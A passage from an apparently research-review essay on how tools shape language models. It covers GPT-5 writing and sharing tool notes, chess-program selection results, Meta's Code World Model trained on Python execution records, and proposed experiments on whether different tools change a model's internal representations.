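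The notes worked well for simple functions. When the models had information about what a function did but not about what inputs it took, they called it without any inputs and never succeeded. With the notes, they succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 95% with complete documentation.

In a harder task, GPT-5 had to choose one of several chess programs to make each move, without information about how they differed. The programs specialised in different phases of the game in one version and differed in strength in the other. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose the best program.

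| Chess programs | No description | Learned notes | Correct description | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 25% |
| Three levels of strength | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% | 33% |

When the programs came in three levels of strength, GPT-5 chose the best one less often than random choice would, even after learning. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 1,572 to 1,756, so the notes helped somewhat. But they described the weakest program as good at spotting immediate tactical gains and the strongest as ideal for complex strategic manoeuvring. These descriptions seem to reflect a mistaken model of the tools, since they present a difference in strength as a difference in style, although Hallinan and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the system had learned when to use each tool.

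One model can also use notes written by another. On a subset of the function-calling tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 0.54 with its own notes and 0.62 with notes by GPT-5. Two models that can read text can therefore share knowledge of a tool without having similar internal vectors. An alignment score computed without the notes in context would not measure this kind of sharing.

### Training on the results of running code

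Meta's Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, learned from tool results during training. Most language models learn programming largely from code as written. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, explains how the team also trained the model on records of what happens when a computer runs the code. If a program starts a total at 0 and then adds 4 and 7, the source code contains those instructions, while the record also gives the total after each line: 0, 4 and 11.

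In these records, the lines of Python are the actions and the local variables' values are the observations. This has the form of an action-conditioned world model, but the environment is a program instead of a physical space. The team recorded over 120 million Python functions and collected 3 million records of language-model agents fixing bugs and filling in missing code in working software projects. They trained the model to predict both the agents' actions and the computer's responses. They kept failed attempts because a failed repair still shows how the software responds.

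The trained model can simulate Python line by line. On CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short functions return, it scored 94.3%. In one example, it wrote a solution to a programming problem, made up test inputs and compared its predictions with the results of running the code, though the team had not directly trained it to do this. The model's overall scores are weaker evidence of what training on the execution records did, because they also reflect the rest of its training, including reinforcement learning on code and mathematics.

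Running code provides a different kind of information from reading a thermometer. If a program depends only on its inputs, the rules of Python already determine every intermediate value. The execution record makes those values explicit but adds no independent fact about the world. A model trained only on source code could in principle work them out, so the information cap would not explain why it differed from a model trained on execution records. It might still never learn to work them out, just as the general language models in the chemistry comparison received atomic coordinates as text and could not use them.

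The records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files. A model trained only on these records could predict a calculation correctly but fail to predict that the program also deleted a folder.

### How to test for a change in representation

Studies so far have measured behaviour: which problems a system solves, which tools it picks and which values it predicts. They have not tested whether training on different tools changes a model's internal representations.

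An experiment could start with several copies of one open model and a simulated house. The first copy would train on thermometer readings from the house, and the second on camera frames from the same hours. A third would train on the same thermometer readings as the first, with the examples in a different random order. Its agreement with the first copy would show how similar two models remain when they have the same tool. A fourth would train on readings shuffled between days, to show the effect of learning the data's format alone.

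Researchers would then give all the copies the same photographs and descriptions, with no tool results in context. If the thermometer and camera copies agreed as closely as the two thermometer copies did with each other, the choice of tool would have made no measurable difference to the arrangement. If they agreed less, researchers could compare neighbour scores for small and large $k$ to see whether the copies differed about broad categories or only about the order within them. They should also ask each copy to predict what happens after someone opens the window, since two models can arrange objects differently and still make the same predictions.

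Researchers could give two more copies the same thermometer but let one control the heater and the other the window, to separate the effects of different actions from those of different information. Affordance theory suggests that each copy would predict the effects of its own device better. Both would already have learned something about the other device from text, so the researchers would need to measure how much each copy's predictions changed with training.

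Copies of one model start with an alignment score of 1, so this experiment can only measure how much different tools lower their alignment. Testing for convergence requires models that differ at the start, such as two from different developers. If training them on different tools in the same house raised their alignment more than training them on shuffled readings did, the shared house would be a likely cause.

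A similar test with code would train one copy of a model on execution records and another on the source code of the same functions. Meta released only checkpoints from after its model was trained on execution records, so they can't be used to compare the model before and after that training.
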